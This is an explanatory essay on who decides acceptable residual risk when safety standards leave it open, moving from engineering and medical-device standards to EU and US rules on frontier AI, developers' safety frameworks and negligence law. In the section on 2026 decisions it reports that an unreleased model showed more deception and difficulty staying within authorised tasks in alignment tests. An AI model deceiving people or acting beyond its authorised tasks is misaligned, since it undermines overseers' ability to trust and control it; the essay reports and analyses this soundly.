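# Who sets the level of acceptable risk when safety standards leave it open

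## What safety standards specify and what they leave open

A safety standard is a published document that sets out how to make a product or system safe. Committees of company engineers, officials, academics and consultants write most of them, under bodies such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Many safety standards prescribe in detail how a manufacturer must look for hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, but contain no figure for the risk that may remain. In established industries, courts, insurers, regulators and approval authorities help decide whether a product is safe enough, while the companies that train the most capable AI models mostly make that decision themselves.

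### Basic terms

ISO and IEC take their shared safety vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which is written for committees that draft standards involving safety. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 text in July 2025. The guide defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Guide 51 gives no formula for combining probability and severity, so an engineer may multiply two numbers or read the result off a grid of severity against probability.

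Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. Every product carries some, so Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". The guide's first edition used "unacceptable" instead, and the current edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. British regulators and many risk analysts distinguish the two. For them, an acceptable risk needs no further reduction, whereas a tolerable risk is one that people put up with for some benefit, provided somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. A risk acceptance criterion is the numerical or verbal rule for deciding whether a given residual risk is tolerable in Guide 51's sense.

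Some criteria concern individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular exposed person dies or suffers harm. Others concern societal risk, the chance of events that harm many people at once, which analysts usually state as a frequency for each number of deaths. Suppose a thousand people live around a plant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of it. If accidents there kill one person at a time, there will be an average of one death every thousand years. If the only possible accident is an explosion that kills everyone, there will be an average of one explosion every million years, with a thousand deaths. Individual risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same in both cases, but societal risk is very different.

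IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. According to part 5 of its 2025 draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), a limit on societal risk is usually one or more lines on a plot of F against N. N is a number of deaths, and F is the cumulative frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. On logarithmic scales the limit is normally a straight line, F = C/Nᵃ. IEC gives no values for the constant C, which sets the height of the line, or the exponent a, which is larger for organisations more averse to large accidents.

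The Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers (IGEM), a British professional body, does set numerical limits for its own industry. For an accident that kills N people, IGEM puts the maximum tolerable frequency at 10⁻²/N per year and the "broadly acceptable" frequency at 10⁻⁴/N per year. For a thousand deaths, the limits are once in 100,000 years and once in ten million years, so the explosion just described would fall between them.

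A performance limit is a measurable value that the product has to meet, such as the stopping distance of a machine travelling at 20 km/h, an example from Guide 51. Whoever sets that distance also decides how much risk may remain from that hazard, even if the standard never mentions a probability. A process standard prescribes how to analyse and manage risk. It can be just as strict about paperwork, testing and review without setting how much risk may remain.

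### Who supplies the criterion

Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". The level can depend on those values, the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands that the product has to meet, and factors such as suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness. These can conflict, and the guide has no procedure for ranking them or for finding out what a society's current values are. It requires each committee to decide who will assess the risk. The committee can assess known hazards of a particular product itself. Otherwise, the users of the standard, typically manufacturers, assess the hazards that they identify.

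ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, belongs to the second group. The American edition, ANSI/AAMI/ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), reproduces the international text word for word. The standard requires each manufacturer to set objective criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The introduction lists doctors, health care providers, governments, industry, patients and the public as stakeholders, and notes that each can value a risk differently against the expected benefits. The manufacturer, one of these stakeholders, judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, taking account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The standard does not cover a doctor's decision to use the device on a particular patient.

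In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who convened the working group behind the standard, explains that a company's top management defines the policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk. The policy must be based on relevant international standards and the regulations of the countries where the company will sell, and it must consider the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. The company then uses the policy to set criteria for each device and records them in a risk management plan. Policies can differ a good deal. One example from the consultancy Johner Institute is a rule that no device may create a risk of catastrophic harm such as death, which the consultancy notes could keep some devices off the market.

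Under IEC 61508, the company that operates the equipment has a similar role. The draft of IEC's new edition of Part 5 (2026), on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, lists inputs to the decision about tolerable risk: legal requirements, guidance from the safety regulator, agreements between the parties involved, industry standards, international discussions and independent expert advice. This list has changed little since IEC's 1997 draft. The new draft also says that the tolerable frequency of an accident will depend on national law and on "the criteria specified by the user organisation". In Britain, the 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) makes the organisation's management responsible for determining tolerable risk. Management also has a legal duty to reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable.

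ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics of road vehicles and replaces "tolerable" with "unreasonable". According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), its requirements serve to avoid "unreasonable residual risk". FAME's *Unreasonable risk* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, cites the standard for the meaning of the term: a risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The phrase leads back to the values of society in Guide 51, again with no means of consulting them. Carmakers and their suppliers have to apply it. (Vehicle law also uses the expression "free from unreasonable risk", with its own methods of approval.)

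### Failure-rate targets and where they come from

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both contain numerical targets for failures, but these apply after the level of acceptable risk has been decided. In IEC 61508, a safety function is an action such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. A safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, expresses how dependably the system must perform that action, and each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. IEC's draft of Part 1 (2025), which has the same title as Part 5, "does not specify the safety integrity level requirements for any safety function", so the company has to work out the level.

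For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, the calculation in its simplest form is a division:

permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency of the accident ÷ frequency without the safety system

Suppose a vessel would burst once in ten years without a shutdown system. An operator that tolerates one burst in 20,000 years needs a system that fails on at most one demand in 2,000. An operator that tolerates one burst in 2,000 years can accept one failure in 200, and therefore a lower integrity level and less demanding design requirements. Both have followed the method correctly, but their results differ tenfold because they started from different tolerable frequencies, which the standard does not specify. The 1997 draft gives a tolerable frequency of one event in 10⁸ hours (about 11,400 years), but only as an example.

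IEC 61508 also limits how low a target a company may set for the failure of a single safety system. The lowest targets are a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand for systems that act rarely and a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for those that act often or continuously. IEC bases these limits on what designers of relatively complex systems can achieve at present, not on how many accidents people should accept. Whether a system meets its target is also less certain than the precise figures suggest because, as IEC concedes, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which arise from faults such as errors in design. IEC nevertheless allows a company to claim that a safety function meets its target if the company has fulfilled all the requirements of the standard.

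The automotive method leaves the company less freedom. Its engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how probable the dangerous situation is, and how well the driver or others could control it. Together, these ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, which determines which requirements apply. The book chapter *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* explains that the ratings are not multiplied into a risk value. The requirements include an evaluation of random hardware failures, covered in the fifth part of the ISO series.

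The same ratings lead every company to the same integrity level, so the ISO committee has in effect decided how much care each class of hazard deserves, which is more than the IEC committee decided. But ISO 26262 still does not set a frequency of injury above which the risk counts as unreasonable, so meeting the hardware targets does not show that society accepts the remaining risk.

### Two makers of one infusion pump

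A hypothetical case illustrates the freedom under ISO 14971. Companies A and B have each designed the same infusion pump, a device that delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. One fault can let the drug flow freely and cause an overdose. Both companies have taken every practicable measure against it, and no regulation or product standard sets a limit for this fault.

The engineers split the probability of harm into two factors, a technique that van Vroonhoven describes as helpful but optional. They estimate that free flow occurs in one infusion in 100,000 and seriously injures one in twenty affected patients. Multiplying the two gives one serious injury per two million infusions, and the companies agree completely on this estimate.

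A's management has compared the pump with the gravity drips it would replace. Its criterion allows up to one serious injury per million infusions, and the pump's risk is half that. B's management has given more weight to the concerns of patients' groups and allows one per ten million, so the pump's risk is five times B's limit.

B's pump could still reach the market. When further risk control is not practicable, ISO 14971 permits a manufacturer to gather data and literature to judge whether the device's benefits outweigh the residual risk. If B's clinicians conclude that the benefits do not outweigh the risk, B must change the design, restrict the intended use or abandon the pump. Meanwhile, A evaluates all the remaining risks of its own pump together and can sell it if the total is acceptable. Both companies conform to the standard, because each derived its criterion from a policy, recorded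 it in the plan, applied it and documented the result. A must inform users of significant residual risks, so a hospital can learn about the overdose hazard, but it will not learn that another manufacturer rejected the same pump.

Outside reviewers narrow the gap somewhat. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess many devices before sale, and according to the Johner Institute they often check a manufacturer's risk acceptance matrix first and especially closely. A reviewer could challenge A's criterion if comparable pumps on the market did clearly better, because manufacturers must take account of the state of the art. But the reviewer would then be comparing A's pump with products whose manufacturers also chose their own criteria.

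### Reasons for leaving the level open

Of the reasons for leaving the level of acceptable risk open, differences in values have the most support in the standards' texts. The introduction to ISO 14971 notes that perceptions of risk vary with cultural background, a society's social and economic conditions, and the patient's state of health. People also react differently to a risk that seems involuntary or that falls on a vulnerable group. A single worldwide figure would override these differences. The objection is that differences between countries are a reason for each country to set its own level, but a weak reason for leaving the choice to manufacturers, who may sell one design in fifty countries under one company policy and who profit from the sale.

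Committees also lack a public mandate. IEC describes its publications as recommendations, and nobody elects the people who write them. The American working group that adopted ISO 14971 in 2019 consisted largely of employees of device manufacturers and consultants. One of its two chairs came from the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, and its published list of members includes no patients' organisation. Such a group might understandably hesitate to decide how many patients a device may injure. But when it leaves that decision open, the management of a single company makes it, and that management has no better mandate and represents a narrower range of interests.

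Standards committees do sometimes judge whether a risk is acceptable. ISO's *Medical devices* (2013), guidance on an earlier edition of ISO 14971, allows a manufacturer to treat the residual risk from a hazard as acceptable if the device meets a product standard that covers it, unless objective evidence such as recalls or reports of injuries indicates otherwise. According to ISO, international standards contain information on risk acceptability "validated during a worldwide evaluation process". This is hard to reconcile with the view that committees should not judge acceptability. It suggests that they will do so for a familiar hazard with a known remedy, but avoid stating the general level of acceptable risk from which such judgements would follow.

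Fear of liability is a more speculative explanation, and a weak account of what manufacturers gain when a standard omits a level of risk. A company may not want a document that states how many injuries it considers tolerable, because a claimant's lawyer could read it out in court, but ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to write down a criterion anyway and keep it in the risk management file. A figure that the defendant chose alone may well be harder to defend than one that a whole industry and its regulator had published. The foreword to IEC 61508 disclaims liability for injury or damage arising from the use of IEC publications, although IEC does not give this as a reason for omitting a level of risk.

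The last reason is that benefits vary by product. Patients may reasonably accept a risk from a heart pump that they would reject from a thermometer, and IEC leaves the choice of integrity levels to people with detailed knowledge of the sector. *EES system freedom from risk that is not tolerable*, an IEC definition for electrical energy storage, includes a note that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". The variation in benefits is a good argument against one number for all medical devices or all electronic systems. It is a much weaker argument against a number for one kind of product, where the benefits are similar from one maker to the next, as they are for the two infusion pumps. The gas engineers' limits show that a professional body can set a level for its own sector.

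### Four questions for comparing mechanisms

When safety standards leave the level of acceptable risk open, courts, insurers, regulators and approval authorities set it in different ways. They differ in who chooses the level, what it is based on, whether it binds before harm occurs or only afterwards, and what happens when a product exceeds it.

Under ISO 14971 alone, the manufacturer's top management sets the level of acceptable risk. It considers regulations, standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' concerns, and largely decides how much weight to give each. The manufacturer must confirm that the overall residual risk is acceptable before it sells the device, and must reassess if later experience shows that an estimated risk no longer meets the criterion. If a device exceeds the level, the manufacturer redesigns it, narrows its intended use or keeps it off the market, under a policy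 that its own management wrote. Outside bodies enforce the standard only where a government agency or a purchaser has adopted it.

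## Who sets acceptable risk for advanced AI today

The European Union's AI Act legally requires suppliers of many AI products to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, but gives no figure for that level. The ISO 14971 standard sets much the same task for makers of medical devices. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, come under separate European rules and state laws in the US. These require them to document how they manage catastrophic risk, but largely let them decide how much risk to accept.

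### Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must run the risk management process. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires that "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the system's overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not state who makes this judgement, but the provider makes it first because it runs the process.

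Other parts of the article narrow the choice. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Before sale, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Suppose two companies sell software that looks for tumours in scans, and one allows it to miss 1 tumour in 50 while the other allows 1 in 200. The Act doesn't set a miss rate, so both could comply if they fixed their thresholds before testing and can defend them as appropriate, unless an authority finds that the first company could feasibly have done better.

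*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk using proportionality and the British principle of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable. This would give officials a test to apply, but Article 9 of the Act does not state that test, and its reference to technical feasibility could support a stricter reading.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product rules, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late.

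### Standards for AI risk management

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write those standards. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

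CEN and CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", the same words as in ISO 14971. It also adopts Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk, which refers to the current values of society. Separate clauses cover the provider's policy for setting criteria, the process for updating them and the criteria for overall residual risk. A note describes consultation as useful when a provider defines its criteria.

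The draft departs from medical device practice by treating interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if nobody suffers a material loss. A maker of infusion pumps can count injuries, but it is much less obvious how a provider would set an acceptable frequency for privacy violations. The draft describes some rights as absolute, meaning that nobody may infringe them under any circumstances. A provider can hardly set a permitted probability of infringing such a right, yet it may be unable to reduce that probability to zero. An annex gives guidance on acceptability criteria for rights.

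CEN members received the draft for comment in May 2026. The German comment period ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and a catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the comment stage has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so anyone who asked for a stated level of risk in 2026 may have to wait for a second edition to get an answer. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

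Two international standards from 2023 leave organisations to set their own risk criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that both standards mainly address narrow AI, which performs a limited task, and were largely written before general-purpose models emerged. Judgements of acceptable risk normally start from a system's intended use, which is hard even to describe for a model that can draft a contract, write malware and answer questions about viruses.

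### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 with a chapter on safety and security. Providers that follow the Code do not get the presumption of conformity that they would get from following a harmonised standard.

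In the central passage, Commitment 4, "Signatories commit to specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to determining whether the risks from their model are acceptable, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They then decide "whether or not to proceed with the development", sale or use of the model. Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that keep the risks acceptable under Commitment 4, so the signatory's criteria also determine how strong its safeguards have to be.

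Before a major decision such as releasing a model, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks. The chapter names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory then analyses each risk, compares it with criteria it set in advance, and adds safeguards if the risk is too high. The level of acceptable risk therefore binds the company before harm occurs, but the company that wants to release the model chooses that level.

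The Code does constrain how signatories carry out these steps. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. But a company can use the best available tests and still allow more risk than another company does.

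Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the office is still enforcing partly against the providers' own criteria, which are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the same difficulty for biological risks, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats and have considerable discretion over all three. The office could presumably challenge a criterion that looked far too lax, but it would have no legal limit to cite.

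### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers face a fine of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, and that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days.

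New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

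None of these duties sets how much risk may remain. They make a developer's choice public and penalize some failures, which is more than ISO 14971 does on its own. But where fines depend on the developer's own promises, a company is less likely to be fined if its framework is vague. Audits have the same weakness if the auditor can only check whether a company followed its own policy and that policy requires very little.

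### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before proceeding.

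Capability thresholds are attractive because a company can test whether its model helps a novice with the steps towards a biological weapon, while it is far harder to estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed and how many others would die. But setting a threshold still means deciding how much risk to accept. A company that requires strong safeguards at a low level of capability accepts less risk than one that waits longer or requires weaker safeguards, even if neither writes down a probability.

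OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, has two tiers, High and Critical. One threshold for AI self-improvement is met when progress equal to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the Critical tier, OpenAI commits to halt development. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

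Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against model theft for each of its Critical Capability Levels. It says these levels carry a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define severe harm. For misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, the company calls its levels exploratory and does not attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them.

Anthropic sets one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

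Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks do not make clear who inside the company can decide on or veto a release. Only Anthropic's described something like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve contained nothing on internal audit. The EU Code asks for more. Under Commitment 8, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for doing so. These measures can make the decision more orderly, but the company still makes it.

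### Grades for published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each framework received a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed every score.

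Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Scores for setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept, were lower still. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Most companies described in words what they want to prevent, and Meta earned 75% on that criterion for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk. No company combined a severity with a probability or documented how it arrived at its tolerance, and there was almost no sign that companies had sought outside guidance or public input.

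The frameworks of xAI and OpenAI describe how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not how probable it may acceptably be. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. An attack that killed 500 people would clearly exceed that threshold but fall short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Neither document specifies whether the company would release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of contributing to such an attack, or would insist on one in a million.

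The grades measure published frameworks, as the researchers acknowledge, and a company may be more careful in private than its framework suggests, or may ignore it. The grades also depend on whether a commitment exists, not on its quality, so a firm could score well with a very permissive threshold. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a score of 18% does not mean a company does 18% of what it should. The finding about risk tolerance depends less on the scoring, since a reader can check whether a framework contains a probability.

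### Two decisions in 2026

In late September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

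This is decent evidence that a developer's own standard can constrain it before release, even when a delay is costly, but weaker evidence that the public can rely on such standards. OpenAI wrote the requirements, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. If its managers had judged the same results acceptable, none of the laws described above set a level of risk that would have stopped them.

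Anthropic has changed what happens if it exceeds its own risk limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each, and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

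Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for external review. Anthropic (2026) presented these measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. They may well do that, because an outside reviewer can dispute a reasoned report more easily than a bare statement that risks are acceptable, but a reviewer's objection does not itself pause development. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", citing the February decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

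### Arguments over developer discretion

Developers know their models best and see training results and internal tests months before anyone else. An official who set a threshold without that information could easily choose a useless one. This is a strong argument for having developers estimate the risk and for giving regulators access to what they know, but a much weaker argument for letting developers choose how much risk is acceptable. The two pump makers in the earlier example had the same knowledge but reached different verdicts because they disagreed about how many injuries to allow.

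Speed is another argument for discretion. Almost four years will have passed between the Commission's request for AI standards and the planned publication of prEN 18228, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) came out less than five months after version 3.0. But public rules can be written faster than formal standards. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter finished about nine months after they were appointed, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

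The most serious argument for leaving companies discretion is that the risks are hard to measure. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and nobody has decades of accident records from which to estimate failure rates. Researchers have proposed numerical thresholds anyway, but a legal limit of one catastrophe in a million years would mean little if nobody could tell whether a model met it. However, companies face the same lack of evidence when they judge their own risks acceptable. A public body could also set capability thresholds, which do not require calculating a probability of catastrophe.

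Critics of leaving the decision to developers can point first to a conflict of interest. The developer earns the revenue from a release, while many of the people who would die in a pandemic or an attack on infrastructure may never have used the model. A patient with an infusion pump, by contrast, receives the treatment along with the risk. There is also some evidence that developers drop thresholds when they become inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but no outside body had to approve the change.

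Competition makes this worse, because a developer may judge its own risk by what its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found clauses allowing this in the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another company had developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that the additional risk from Anthropic's models "would be small". This can be reasonable for a single company, since its restraint would do little good if the same capability were available elsewhere. But if ten companies reason this way, each can add risk that looks minor beside what the others have already created, and the total may be far higher than any of them would have accepted at the start.

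## Courts and the standard of reasonable care

A court can overrule a company's view of how much risk is acceptable, but normally only after somebody has been harmed. The main route is a negligence claim, in which the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care, and caused the harm by doing so. The standard of care is the conduct the court expects of a reasonable person or company in the same position. In the United States a jury usually decides whether the defendant met it, and in Britain a judge does.

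Judges and juries ask whether a reasonable company would have taken a precaution that the defendant left out, such as a guard on a machine or a second check of a dose. They seldom say what chance of injury is acceptable. If they decide that a reasonable company would have taken the precaution, the defendant pays damages, and other companies can infer that the risk without it was too high. This inference is imprecise because American juries rarely explain their verdicts and most claims settle before trial.

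### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge's hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the day before, and if he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended.

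Hand used P for the probability that the barge would break away, L for the loss if she did, and B for the burden of adequate precautions. The owner was negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded in wartime and that crews were moving barges in a hurry during the short January days, and concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours.

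Suppose a fairground ride has a 1% chance per year of throwing out a rider, at a cost of $100,000. A second latch would cut the chance to 0.2% for $400 a year. It would prevent an expected loss of $800 a year, so an operator who goes without it is negligent. An automatic stop would remove the remaining 0.2% for $1,500 a year, but it would prevent an expected loss of only $200 a year, so the operator doesn't have to buy it. A court that reasoned this way would have accepted a residual risk of 0.2% per year without choosing that number directly.

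Suppose a frontier developer could spend $1 billion to test a model for six more months before release, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 trillion. One expert testifies that the tests would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which makes them worth $10 billion, ten times their cost. Another puts the reduction at 1 in 100 million, which makes them worth $1 million, a thousandth of their cost. There is no record of past catastrophes that would show which expert is right.

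The formula is no more helpful when the potential loss is larger. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, even the second expert's estimate makes the tests worth $800 million, and a slightly higher value per life would change the result. If the loss is large enough, the formula can justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable risk, including not building the model at all. The benefits people would lose through delay count against precaution, but they are also hard to estimate.

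Hand recognised a milder form of this problem in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), where he wrote that the statistics needed to estimate the probability are never available and that the possible injuries vary too much to estimate. The formula works best as a reminder of what to compare, in cases where the jury has some everyday sense of how large the quantities are. British judges made a similar comparison in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) but gave more weight to safety.

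### Small risks and common practice

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that people may sometimes ignore a small risk they can foresee. A batsman at a Manchester cricket ground hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone outside her house, about a hundred yards from the wicket. Players had hit a ball out of the ground about six times in thirty years. The Lords decided the club had not been negligent, because the chance of hitting somebody on that quiet road was so small.

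Lord Reid thought the club should consider how likely a ball was to hit somebody and how serious the injury would be. Unlike Hand, he didn't think it should consider how difficult the injury would be to prevent. If a club could not play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. On this view, expense is no excuse above a certain level of risk, although Reid didn't give a figure for that level.

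Lord Reid narrowed the *Bolton* rule for small risks in the second *Wagon Mound* case (1966), decided by the Privy Council, a British court that heard appeals from Australia. A ship had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged other vessels. The oil had been very unlikely to ignite, but stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so the ship's operators were liable. Lord Reid reasoned that a reasonable person neglects a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. An AI developer that skipped a cheap safeguard could therefore not rely much on *Bolton*, particularly if the possible harm was much worse than an injury from a cricket ball.

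A defendant may also argue that its competitors take no more care than it does. Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost barges full of coal in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. The trial judge had found that carrying radios was almost universal among such tugs. Hand doubted that, but still held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case for the principle that custom does not override reasonable practice, and attributes the result to the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

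Custom is still evidence of reasonable care, and in medical negligence it is often decisive. But custom may not protect a developer that relaxes its safeguards when a rival has released something equally dangerous, because a jury could decide that both companies were careless.

### Design defects and compliance with standards

Product liability differs from negligence in that the court judges the product instead of the maker's conduct. For design defects, many American courts use a risk-utility test. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, set out this test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998). A design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. In some California cases, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the manufacturer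 has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

The earlier infusion pump example shows how little these tests depend on an overall level of risk. Both makers had taken every practicable measure, so a patient injured by company A's pump would have trouble naming a reasonable alternative design and would probably lose in a court that required one. Company B's criterion, which ruled out the same risk, would hardly matter. The Restatement does allow a court to find a product defective without an alternative design if the product is very dangerous and has very little use, but its example is an exploding cigar, which is far less useful than an infusion pump.

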